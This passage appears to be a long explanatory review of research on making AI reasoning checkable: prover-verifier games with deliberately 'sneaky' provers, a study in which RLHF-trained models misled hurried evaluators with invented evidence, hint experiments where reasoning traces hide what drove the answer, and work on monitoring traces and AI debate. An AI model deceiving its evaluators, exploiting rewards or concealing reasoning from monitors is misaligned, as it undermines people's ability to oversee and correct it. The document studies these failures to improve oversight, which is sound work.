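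Their evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker. The paper reports that contractors became worse at judging these solutions over the rounds, but the figures come from a pilot study with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, and the researchers warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue alone could produce a decline, and learning would hide part of a real one, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was or whether it existed.

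When GPT-4 graded sneaky solutions in small portions, the average portion improved over the rounds but the worst one stayed very poor. This suggests that the sneaky prover was learning to confine its mistakes to one place. One solution from round 3 is about painting 1,150 square feet with gallons of paint that each cover 400. It sets up the right division but gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three. A tired reader could easily miss that. The small verifier gave this solution a high score, but it also gave one to a solution from the same round with errors that would be obvious to most people. That solution says that November has 11 days and that 28 − 11 = 14.

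To test soundness more directly, the researchers trained new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers, using three rewards, and counted the training steps needed to find convincing wrong solutions. The number of steps generally rose with each round. After the initial round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation. Two of the three attacks still succeeded against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computation until round 4.

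The paper defines soundness over every prover in the family, so three attacks can show only that the verifier has become harder to fool. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees against every possible prover from limits on the average error. It describes the self-proving models of Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, which require soundness against every prover and use a fixed, manually specified verifier to check each answer. Kirchner and colleagues had to train their verifier to recognize good solutions, because nobody can write rules that catch every flaw in ordinary prose.

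The method also depends on how much weaker the verifier is than the prover. Training behaved similarly for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation, but became unstable with a ten-thousandth. One prover trained with a verifier that small answered the Shawna problem by rambling at length about "useful notations" and concluded that somebody had paid 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. The researchers suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check anything, while a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused these results. If the pattern is real, developers would have to adjust the verifier's size as their models improve, and it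 is unclear how they would know which size best represents a human reader.

In a further pilot experiment, the prover had no assigned role and earned its reward only by convincing the verifier, which the researchers retrained each round on the prover's mistakes. The verifier became harder to fool, but contractors showed no significant improvement across rounds. The pilot is too small to prove that the roles are necessary. Still, making a checker more robust may not make the work easier for people to check.

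### The price of legibility

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write work that others can check a "legibility tax". OpenAI says the method kept about half of the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

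Whether greater legibility justifies the loss of accuracy depends on what the reader does with the solutions. Suppose a reader misjudges one in ten of the legible model's solutions and two in ten of the other model's, in line with OpenAI's finding of "nearly twice" as many errors, and errs equally often on right and wrong answers. From 100 legible solutions, of which 40 are wrong, the reader accepts 54 right answers and 4 wrong ones. From 100 less legible solutions, of which 20 are wrong, the reader accepts 64 right answers and the same number of wrong ones.

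This calculation probably favors the less legible model too much, because contractors had the most trouble with problems that this model often got wrong. Even so, it suggests that legibility must improve checking a great deal to make up for a large loss of accuracy on easy problems. The case for legibility is stronger when errors have serious consequences, or when a model might be trying to deceive its readers.

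The accuracy lost by making solutions easier to read can also vary. The researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were easier to read. They also made the prover work out the answer and explain it in the same text, and they think separating these jobs might reduce or eliminate the loss.

A more serious restriction is that the method needs problems with known answers. The verifier uses the answers to learn which solution in a pair is right, and the prover's reward also depends on them. For school math, a file of answers is enough, but people most need help judging work that has no answer key. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers will also write legibly about other problems. They did not test this, and they used only one collection of problems.

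With enough time, most of the contractors could presumably have solved these problems themselves, so the 45-second limit stood in for a gap in ability. A clearer layout can help readers who are short of time, but it may not help those who don't know a technique until they learn it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about hurried readers, but only suggestive about people supervising a system that knows more than they do.

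### A separate model to write the explanation

Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, took up the suggestion to separate solving from explaining. They first train a solver to get right answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's working, and rewrites the working for the verifier. A faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator is given the right answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

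This changes what completeness means. Kirchner and colleagues required the prover to be right about everything, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation when its answer is right. The solver can then sometimes be wrong without making its correct solutions harder to check. Kim and Lee prove a similar theorem, and also show that a translator in equilibrium always keeps the solver's answer. If that answer is wrong, the idealised game still rewards the translator for making it convincing, so the reader depends on the verifier alone to catch the error. The reward used in practice partly corrects this by penalising the translator for an above-average score when the solver is wrong.

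The experiment used small models that were already old in 2026. Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) was the solver and translator, and Qwen2 (1.5 billion) was the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. Kim and Lee's reconstruction of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%.

On these figures, the translator recovers nearly all the lost accuracy, but this was almost guaranteed because its instructions include the solver's final answer and require it to end with that answer. The 22.3% is also not a fair measure of the original method, because Kim and Lee changed the training procedure and stopped it at round 4. They suggest that the ordinary prover may have performed worse because it had no room to reason before writing its explanation.

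Whether people can check the translations matters more, but no human judged them. Kim and Lee report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. In their printed example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translation states that yesterday's figure was 42, calculates today's as 3 × 42 = 126, and gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round contains the same two steps but gives the answer as 126.

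A reader who compares these texts line by line can't tell which is better until the final number, and must then go back to the question to see which is right. The correct version leaves out the addition, which the solver's own working showed. Missing steps are the kind of flaw that participants in the study by Park and colleagues noticed least. The translator was trained to satisfy a small verifier, and in this example its output is shorter but less complete than the solver's. One example proves little about the rest, but it is a good reason to test the method on people before calling its output legible.

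A translation also can't be treated as a record of how the model reached its answer. But using a separate translator may help people who monitor the original reasoning, because the developer doesn't have to train the reasoning trace itself to look good. Kirchner and colleagues worry that such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

### Rewarding steps and rewarding approval

Prover-verifier games don't require people to judge solutions during training, whereas other methods rely on people to judge either individual steps or the finished work.

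In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used human judgements of individual steps to train models for math. This addresses a weakness of the prover-verifier game, because a labeller can reject an invalid cancellation even when it leads to the right answer. But Kirchner and colleagues call this supervision expensive, and it requires labellers who can tell whether each step is right, an ability that is in doubt when the work gets harder. Labellers could also approve every line of Sara's bill and miss the discount. Rewarding the final answer needs no labellers, which makes it much easier to apply to large numbers of problems, but it led to the unreadable solutions that Kirchner and colleagues set out to fix.

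Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is based on rewarding a model when people approve of its finished work. People rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to get high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook certain mistakes, training can favour outputs that contain them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it.

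The researchers used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in that time. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The passage task used two rewards, one based on ratings of arguments for this task and the other on general preferences between chatbot outputs. For the programs, the researchers imitated human judgement by rewarding a program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

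| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely rose. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models backed wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote partly incorrect programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

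Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the training program had cut the passages to about 482 tokens and had not shown them at all to the model that supplied the reward. They had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it rated 86–88% of examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. In their rerun, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The model seldom had enough information to find the right answer, and the reward could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could improve little except how persuasive the model sounded.

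When the critics supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason first, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. The critics conclude that the missing text entirely explains why the measured reward rose without accuracy. But when they removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Something about the older model or the other settings must therefore also have contributed.

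Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They found milder truncation in the programming task, where the limit cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but did not retrain a model on the full text. The figures in the table are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but they do show what can happen to hurried evaluators when a model trains against a reward that barely depends on the truth. Nobody disputes that the evaluators approved many more wrong answers after training, and in real use a reward can depend just as little on the truth if the raters lack the time or knowledge to check the answers.

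In the prover-verifier game, Kirchner and colleagues also reward convincing solutions, but they use an answer key to reverse the reward when a convincing solution in the helpful role is wrong. Without the key, the method would lose its main safeguard against the failure that Wen and colleagues studied, in which models learn to make wrong answers convincing.

### Competence that resists explanation

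All these methods assume that someone can write down good reasons for a good answer, which doesn't seem to be true of some skills. A Go program such as AlphaGo searches through possible sequences of moves, and it can show these to a person. But it also relies on a neural network that has learned from an enormous number of games how promising a position is, and no short argument captures that judgement. A human master who played only moves they could fully justify in words would probably play worse.

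Asking for reasons can also produce reasons that played no part in reaching the conclusion. A person who decides by intuition may come up with a tidy argument afterwards. If somebody refutes the argument, the person often keeps the conclusion, because it never depended on the argument, but may instead give up a sound intuition because the argument for it was weak. A translator trained to justify a solver's fixed answer is in a similar position. Refuting its explanation shows that the explanation is bad, but the solver's answer may still be right.

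The objection is weaker where an answer can come with conclusive evidence, such as Cole's multiplication. A reader can check a model's proof even if nobody can describe how the model found it. Training for legibility requires only a justification that is valid on its own, and in mathematics a correct answer often has one even if the solver found it by intuition.

School math is especially well suited to checkable solutions, since nearly every right answer has a short derivation. The legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues measured therefore probably doesn't reflect knowledge that words can't express. It more likely comes from the training, for instance because one model had to play both the helpful and the sneaky role. Because the result comes from school math, it doesn't show how large the tax would be for a medical diagnosis or a judgement about which research project will succeed.

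The researchers accept that some tasks are beyond their method. People recognise faces easily but struggle to explain in words why a face belongs to a particular person. For these tasks, a track record may be better evidence than an explanation. People can judge a Go program by whether it wins, and a diagnostic system by whether it was right about patients whose conditions later became clear. But a track record takes time to build, and somebody must eventually learn the right answers. It also describes average performance, so it gives a reader little help in deciding whether a particular answer is wrong.

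## The long reasoning traces of current models

Kirchner and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for right answers made its solutions to school math problems hard to read. Developers now train reasoning models in much the same way, on a far larger scale. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes two published examples. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reward depended on a correct final answer and the required output format. For Kimi K1.5, it depended largely on the final answer. In DeepSeek's method, the model writes a group of attempts at the same problem and a program scores each one. The content of the trace doesn't directly affect the score. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the attempts that scored above the group's average.

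Traces tend to grow under this training. In a longer trace, the model can try a method, test the result and start again, which probably leads to the right answer more often. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* compared 12 open models and found that average trace length ranged from 686 tokens for the smaller of two Gemma models to 5,716 tokens, or roughly 4,000 words, for Nvidia's OpenReasoning model.

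*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier chatbots learned almost entirely from text that people had written or rated, so human readers shaped what the models wrote. Reinforcement learning on final answers treats the reasoning trace much like the numbers inside the model. The trace only has to lead to a good result, even if a person can't understand it. Most traces are still in ordinary language because the models learned to write from human text before this training began. More reinforcement learning could weaken that habit, and the paper cites earlier experiments in which models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English.

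Most people who use the best-known systems never see the full reasoning trace. The developers of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash gave outside programmers only a summary, which is why the comparison of 12 models left those three out. A summary is easier to read, but readers can't tell whether a step it omits is also missing from the trace. Research on traces therefore relies on open models or on access inside a company. Korbak and colleagues warn that if full traces were published, developers might feel pressure to train models to produce traces that look safe.

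### Can the trace be followed?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who scored traces that lead to correct answers from 0 to 4 on two measures. Legibility, in their weaker sense of the word, measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the text unaided. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. The rater's instructions include these examples, for a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4 and a final answer of 5.

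| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and works through to 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same reasoning in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Shows all the arithmetic without mentioning the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Says only that √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Works through to 5, then rejects it because of an invented "law of triangles" | 4 | 4 |

Emmons and colleagues scored five models on difficult test sets, including graduate-level science questions and competition math. Average scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% for legibility and from 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage. In occasional lapses, DeepSeek-R1 switched to Chinese, and Alibaba's Qwen3 seemed to guess at a crucial step without marking it as a guess.

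Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the traces in this study. The researchers checked that its scores fell when they garbled traces or removed steps, but they did not compare its scores on ordinary traces with those of human readers. A capable model may fill in a gap that would stop a person, and the researchers acknowledge that the steps a trace can omit without losing marks depend on the rater's ability. The scores also don't penalise length or wrong turns. A trace of 1,000 steps can score 100% even though few people would finish reading it, and the last row of the table shows that a trace can get full marks while ending in nonsense.

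The comparison of 12 models measures transfer utility, which is whether a weaker model can use a stronger model's trace, and doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. The researchers cut a trace off at different points, gave the first part to the weaker model, and recorded whether it then reached the right answer.

Suppose a weak model can't work out Sara's bill by itself. One trace has four steps: the apples cost $8, the oranges cost $6, $8 + $6 = $14, and the answer is $14. If the weak model fails when given only the first step but succeeds when given the first two, three or four, this trace scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. Another trace also has four steps: this is a shopping problem, there are two kinds of fruit, their costs should be added, and the answer is $14. This trace is also easy to read, but it leaves out the calculation. The weak model succeeds only when given the answer, so the trace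 scores 0.25.

The first measure averages the weak model's success when it is given anywhere from the first 2% of the trace to all of it, and then averages over many problems. A trace could score well on this by stating the answer in its first line, so a second measure tracks how evenly the points where the weak model first succeeds are spread.

The researchers collected 84,396 traces on competition math, graduate-level science and law school admission questions, and passed them to two small models from Microsoft and Meta. They conclude that the traces of the most accurate models and of the most efficient ones (those with short, unrepetitive traces) helped the weaker models least. Their ranking only partly supports this. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, was right 81% of the time and came 10th of 12 in the paper's table (11th in its text) on transfer utility, which is how much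 a model's traces helped the weaker models. But Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third on accuracy, came first and third on transfer utility. The paper reports a weak negative correlation of −0.35 between accuracy and transfer utility, but the ranks in its table give a correlation of only about −0.1.

The link with length is much clearer. Longer traces helped the weaker models more, with a correlation of 0.68, and Magistral, which had some of the shortest traces, came last. This complicates advice to shorten traces. Extra steps give a small model more to build on, but a person may get bored reading them all, and the study included no people.

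It did test whether small models could judge the traces. The researchers had a larger model plant a wrong answer partway through correct traces and carry it confidently to the end. They also collected natural mistakes on problems that most of the 12 models got wrong. In math, the small models judged traces with high transfer utility more accurately, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. On DeepSeek-R1's traces, a score combining the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were correct was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.85 for natural ones. On GPT-OSS-120B's traces, it fell from 0.83 to 0.47, so tests that use only planted errors can overstate how well small models catch natural ones.

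For the science questions, the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for trace length. Their explanation is that a reader can recheck arithmetic from the page, but needs to know some chemistry to recheck a chemical claim. If so, clearer writing will help least with unfamiliar subjects.

### Is the trace valid?

People can rarely check thousands of long traces step by step, so Puduppully and colleagues used problems whose solutions a program could check. The problems come from iGSM, which generates artificial word problems and records which quantities each answer depends on. In one problem, the task is to find how many organs a salt marsh contains, given facts about its manatees and the parts of each manatee. Numbers wrap around at 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16. The program checks that each trace defines every quantity, uses the right quantities in every step, gets the arithmetic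 right and ends with the requested quantity.

The researchers trained small models only on valid traces with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems. To find out how much the traces helped, they also trained models on traces with the words of the opening shuffled, and one model to answer without a trace.

| Operations needed | Accuracy, valid training traces | Invalid traces among those correct answers | Accuracy, first 10% of sentences scrambled | Accuracy, first 30% scrambled | Accuracy, no trace |
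|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 98.5% | 74.9% | 24.7% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 83.9% | 43.5% | 18.0% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 60.1% | 27.8% | 17.7% |

On the hardest problems, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers came with an invalid trace. A little under half of those traces had a fault that could be detected without seeing the problem, usually that the program could not parse them. The other 384 had correct arithmetic and looked fine on their own, but nearly all used a wrong quantity somewhere. A reader who checked only the calculations would have accepted faulty derivations for about one in six of the correct answers.

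The 31.6% figure is probably higher than the share of arguments most people would call invalid. The researchers' example of a wrong quantity is a step that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands. The two numbers are equal in the problem, so a mathematician would accept the step. Lucky answers are also more likely than in ordinary arithmetic, because there are only 23 possible answers and always guessing zero is right about 15% of the time. The trend is more informative than the figure itself. A right answer became steadily weaker evidence of a sound derivation as the problems moved beyond those the models were trained on, even though the models had been trained only on valid traces and had no incentive to conceal anything.

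*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* concerns right answers; when an answer is wrong, people hope to find a mistake in the trace. Hegde (2026) tested this in *Detection Is Not Enough*, using a program to check every equation in the traces of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model, on the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K. Of the traces that led to wrong answers, 67.1% contained no false equation.

In one arithmetic problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. A model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are true, and the trace ends with an amount of money, as it should, but the model had no reason to multiply the eggs by three. An attentive person would see this at once. A detector that looked for signs of trouble within the trace did not flag it. Overall, the detector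 flagged only 12% of the traces that carried out a wrong plan correctly, compared with 18% of the traces that were right.

Hegde then looked outside the trace, by changing a number in the question. If the trace describes a real method, the same method should work on the new question. With the price raised from $2 to $5, the steps above lead to $205, but the model answered $450, so the steps didn't describe what it did with the new question. Across 847 traces, those that passed this test were right 61% of the time, compared with 32% for all traces. But the test also rejected 46% of the correct traces, partly because the model often got the changed question wrong.

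Finding errors also did little to fix them. When the model retried the answers that the program's first detector flagged, it corrected 58 wrong answers but replaced 50 right ones with wrong ones, a net gain of 8 out of 1,319 questions. With this model, the detector had to be right about 86% of the time for retries to correct more answers than they spoiled.

Both experiments used weak models. The iGSM models have 124 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, and were trained only on artificial problems. LLaMA-2-7B-chat got only 27.8% of the GSM8K questions right, a score that current models far exceed. The percentages therefore can't be applied to current models, and Hegde expects that the balance between finding and repairing errors may differ too. The argument about what a check can detect doesn't depend on the model, because an error in the choice of method, like the missing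 discount on Sara's bill, leaves no false equation behind.

### Does the text show what mattered?

A reader of a thousand-step trace might hope to find the few steps that decided the answer and check those closely. Du and colleagues measured which steps these were by having the model finish the solution many times from each point. A step's importance, which they call its advantage, is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

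where s is the text so far and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance that the model reaches its eventual answer when it continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the same chance once it has also written a. They estimated each chance from 50 continuations and counted a step as consequential if they could be 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

A step with no advantage may still be a necessary part of the argument. If a model always gets Sara's bill right, no step changes its chance of writing $14, even though the price of the oranges is needed to calculate the bill. The measure identifies the points at which the outcome was still uncertain.

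Only 1.8% of steps were consequential in the math solutions of a small Qwen3 model with its "thinking" mode off, and the share was even lower with the mode on. Du and colleagues trained other models to find these steps from the text alone. Of the 0.5% of steps that these models rated most important, 55–60% were consequential in solutions with wrong answers, close to the best that measurement noise allowed, but only 8–16% were in solutions with right answers. Some of the steps in wrong solutions may have been easy to find, because the consequential step was often the last one, where the model stated an answer that its working had not led up to.

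The text of a successful solution therefore gave little sign of which steps had made it succeed. The judges were language models, but in the study by Lim and colleagues, people also disagreed about which steps mattered.

Researchers can test more directly whether a trace includes what determined the answer by supplying the cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should include it.

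Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's summary of their results in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. When a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit such hints for reward, its traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

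Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates varied more with model family and training method than with size, which suggests that developers have some control over them. They also depended on how the cases were classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints in which the user suggested an answer, the methods agreed little more than expected by chance.

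In a simpler keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces contained words acknowledging the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Ordinary users who see only the answer would therefore usually not learn about the hint. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A more innocent explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning that came before it.

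Du and colleagues tried a similar test on 100 moral dilemmas, with a cue that pushed the model towards the less popular verdict. Without the cue, 58% of responses contained at least one consequential step. With the cue, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained such a step. In most of the cued responses without one, the verdict was close to settled before the reasoning started and stayed that way throughout.

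### Whether hard tasks force reasoning into the open

Korbak and colleagues give a reason to expect written reasoning to reveal more on harder tasks. Nearly all large language models are Transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. A result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model outputs it as text and then processes that text. A calculation with more successive stages than the layers can handle must therefore pass through the text. Cole's audience needed the blackboard for a similar reason, since very few people can multiply a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one in their heads.

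From this they derive the "externalized reasoning property": on sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its trace as working memory, and by default people can understand that trace. They distinguish this necessity from a tendency to think out loud, which a model could lose without becoming less capable. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues make the related claim that if a model can't complete a harmful task without written reasoning, it will have trouble hiding that reasoning from whoever reads the trace. But on easy tasks, the trace may be a justification that the model adds afterwards.

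On this account, the hint experiments are a poor test because a model can adopt a suggested answer without working anything out, so it can leave the hint out of its trace and still give that answer. The results do show that the tendency to think out loud is unreliable, which Korbak and colleagues accept.

The iGSM results fit the claim of necessity, because these small models needed the text. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained on valid traces was right four times as often as the model that wrote no traces.

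The models did not need their whole trace to be readable. Those with scrambled openings never produced a valid trace, but one of them matched the accuracy of the model trained on valid traces, and another was right three times as often as the model with no trace. The traces were not entirely unreadable, since the scrambled part still contained names and numbers and the rest was in order. The case is also artificial, because the researchers taught the models to write that way. But it does show that the two parts of the externalized reasoning property are separate. The model's design guarantees that the text carries information on hard problems, but only habits learned from human writing make that information readable, and training on final answers does not protect those habits.

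The traces also became less trustworthy as the problems got longer, because a larger share of the correct answers had invalid traces. This may seem to conflict with the near-perfect coverage scores that Emmons and colleagues report on hard questions, but those scores come from much stronger models, and the rater judged whether the necessary reasoning appeared somewhere in the trace, not whether every step was sound. A model can depend on a trace even when some of its steps are wrong.

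Two findings by Du and colleagues leave open whether the model needed the text it wrote. Solutions to harder competition problems almost always contained a consequential step, while solutions to easier ones often did not, and they infer that reasoning contributes more on hard problems. They also found that turning on the thinking mode raised the share of solutions that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, from 24% to 61%, and concluded that these problems were effectively solved before the response began. But each continuation included all the remaining reasoning, so a model that reliably works out the answer in writing would get the same result in this test as one that already had the answer before it began writing.

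Whether a task is "sufficiently difficult" also depends on the model. As models get better at reasoning internally, they need to write less down, so a task that forces one model to write out its reasoning may not force its successor to do so. Korbak and colleagues add that some new designs reason in internal numbers instead of words and might not need to write down any of their reasoning. Some dangerous actions may also take little reasoning, and a trace that shows some of the reasoning can leave out the part that matters.

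The argument is therefore more useful for detecting bad intentions than for checking answers. A monitor that searches traces for a plan to deceive only has to recognise the plan, so it can succeed even if the plan is badly reasoned. A person checking whether an answer is right has to judge the reasoning itself, which is harder on the tasks where the model is most likely to write its reasoning down.

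Even the advantage for monitors may not last. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become less useful for monitoring.

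## Human judges assisted by AI critics and debaters

When a person can't judge a long solution alone, a second AI system might show them where to look. Suppose again that a model gives Sara's bill as $14 because it left out the $1 discount. A critic reads the solution and lists possible faults, including the missing discount. In a debate, one system argues for $14 and another for $13, and a person decides between them. People can also divide the problem into small questions, such as what the oranges cost and whether the shop gives a discount, and answer each separately.

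Help from an AI critic or debater gives the person less to read and may reveal that the solution left something out, which no single line would show. But the critic or debater can also make mistakes or argue well for a wrong answer, so the person still has to judge its help.

### Critics that list flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

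For each text, the researchers collected one summary from the model, one written honestly by a person and one in which the same person hid a flaw. Six people then looked for faults, two per summary. One of each pair worked alone, and the other saw eight criticisms written by the model. People with this help wrote about 50% more criticisms. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone.

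These figures could rise just because people accept bad criticisms. The researchers therefore asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries what flaw they had hidden. Participants found it 27% of the time without help and 45% with help. The summary writers considered 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest. Help did make participants better at finding the hidden flaws, but they still missed more than half of them.

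Part of the problem may be that AI critics don't point out every flaw they can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could recognize a poor summary with how well they could name its flaw, and saw no sign that the gap narrowed in larger models.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe them. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the programs. They could run the code and took about 50 minutes per review. Both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained for this task, caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The researchers think this was mainly because the humans wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they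 didn't know some of the specialised libraries. For programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Longer reviews caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones and trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would help reviewers most.

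When contractors started from CriticGPT's review and could edit it, their reviews were about as complete as the model's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews people wrote alone. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they acted mainly as a filter. This is useful if they can recognise invented bugs, but the study used short pieces of code rather than large programs with many connected files.

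CriticGPT was also run on training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Contractors then reviewed the answers it had flagged, with its criticism in front of them. In 24% of cases, they agreed that it had found a serious problem and lowered the rating substantially. In a separate check without a critic, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Roughly three in four of its criticisms did not lead contractors to lower the rating substantially.

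Experts might be better at telling good AI criticisms from bad ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, including reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.0. One scientist could confirm a point because it concerned a paper he or she had written. Another considered one AI review better than all the human ones, but said that the human reviews made points "that can only come from years of experience". These comments come from a list of AI criticisms that the experts had accepted as correct, so they can't show how often the AI reviewers were wrong. Having scientists judge the criticisms also doesn't test whether criticisms help an expert judge a paper.

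### Debates decided by a person

When an AI critic working alone invents a bug, only the person reading the critique can challenge it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving the critic an opponent. Two AI systems try to convince a human judge of different answers. Each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes, and the hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

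A debate can also narrow a large disagreement to a small one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of one system that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The writer goes through the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a software library. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

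The first experiments with human judges had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates, without full access to the information, did not make judges more accurate on reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text the judges could not see. Their judges did better with a debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in a similar setting. They found that debate helped, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

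The successful experiments are good evidence that debate can pass on missing information, but weak evidence that it can make up for missing skill. The judges in those experiments couldn't see the text but could understand quotes from it, so a debater could supply most of what they needed by quoting the right sentence. Someone who doesn't know any organic chemistry can see every relevant fact and still not know which debater is using the facts correctly. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate without a hidden text, using weaker AI models as judges, and found that it did not consistently do better than letting the judges answer directly.

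The comparison with consultancy also makes debate look better than it might in practice. The researchers told the consultant which answer to defend, and it was the wrong one half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right 50% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. An ordinary AI system doesn't argue for a randomly chosen answer, so if it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will be too.

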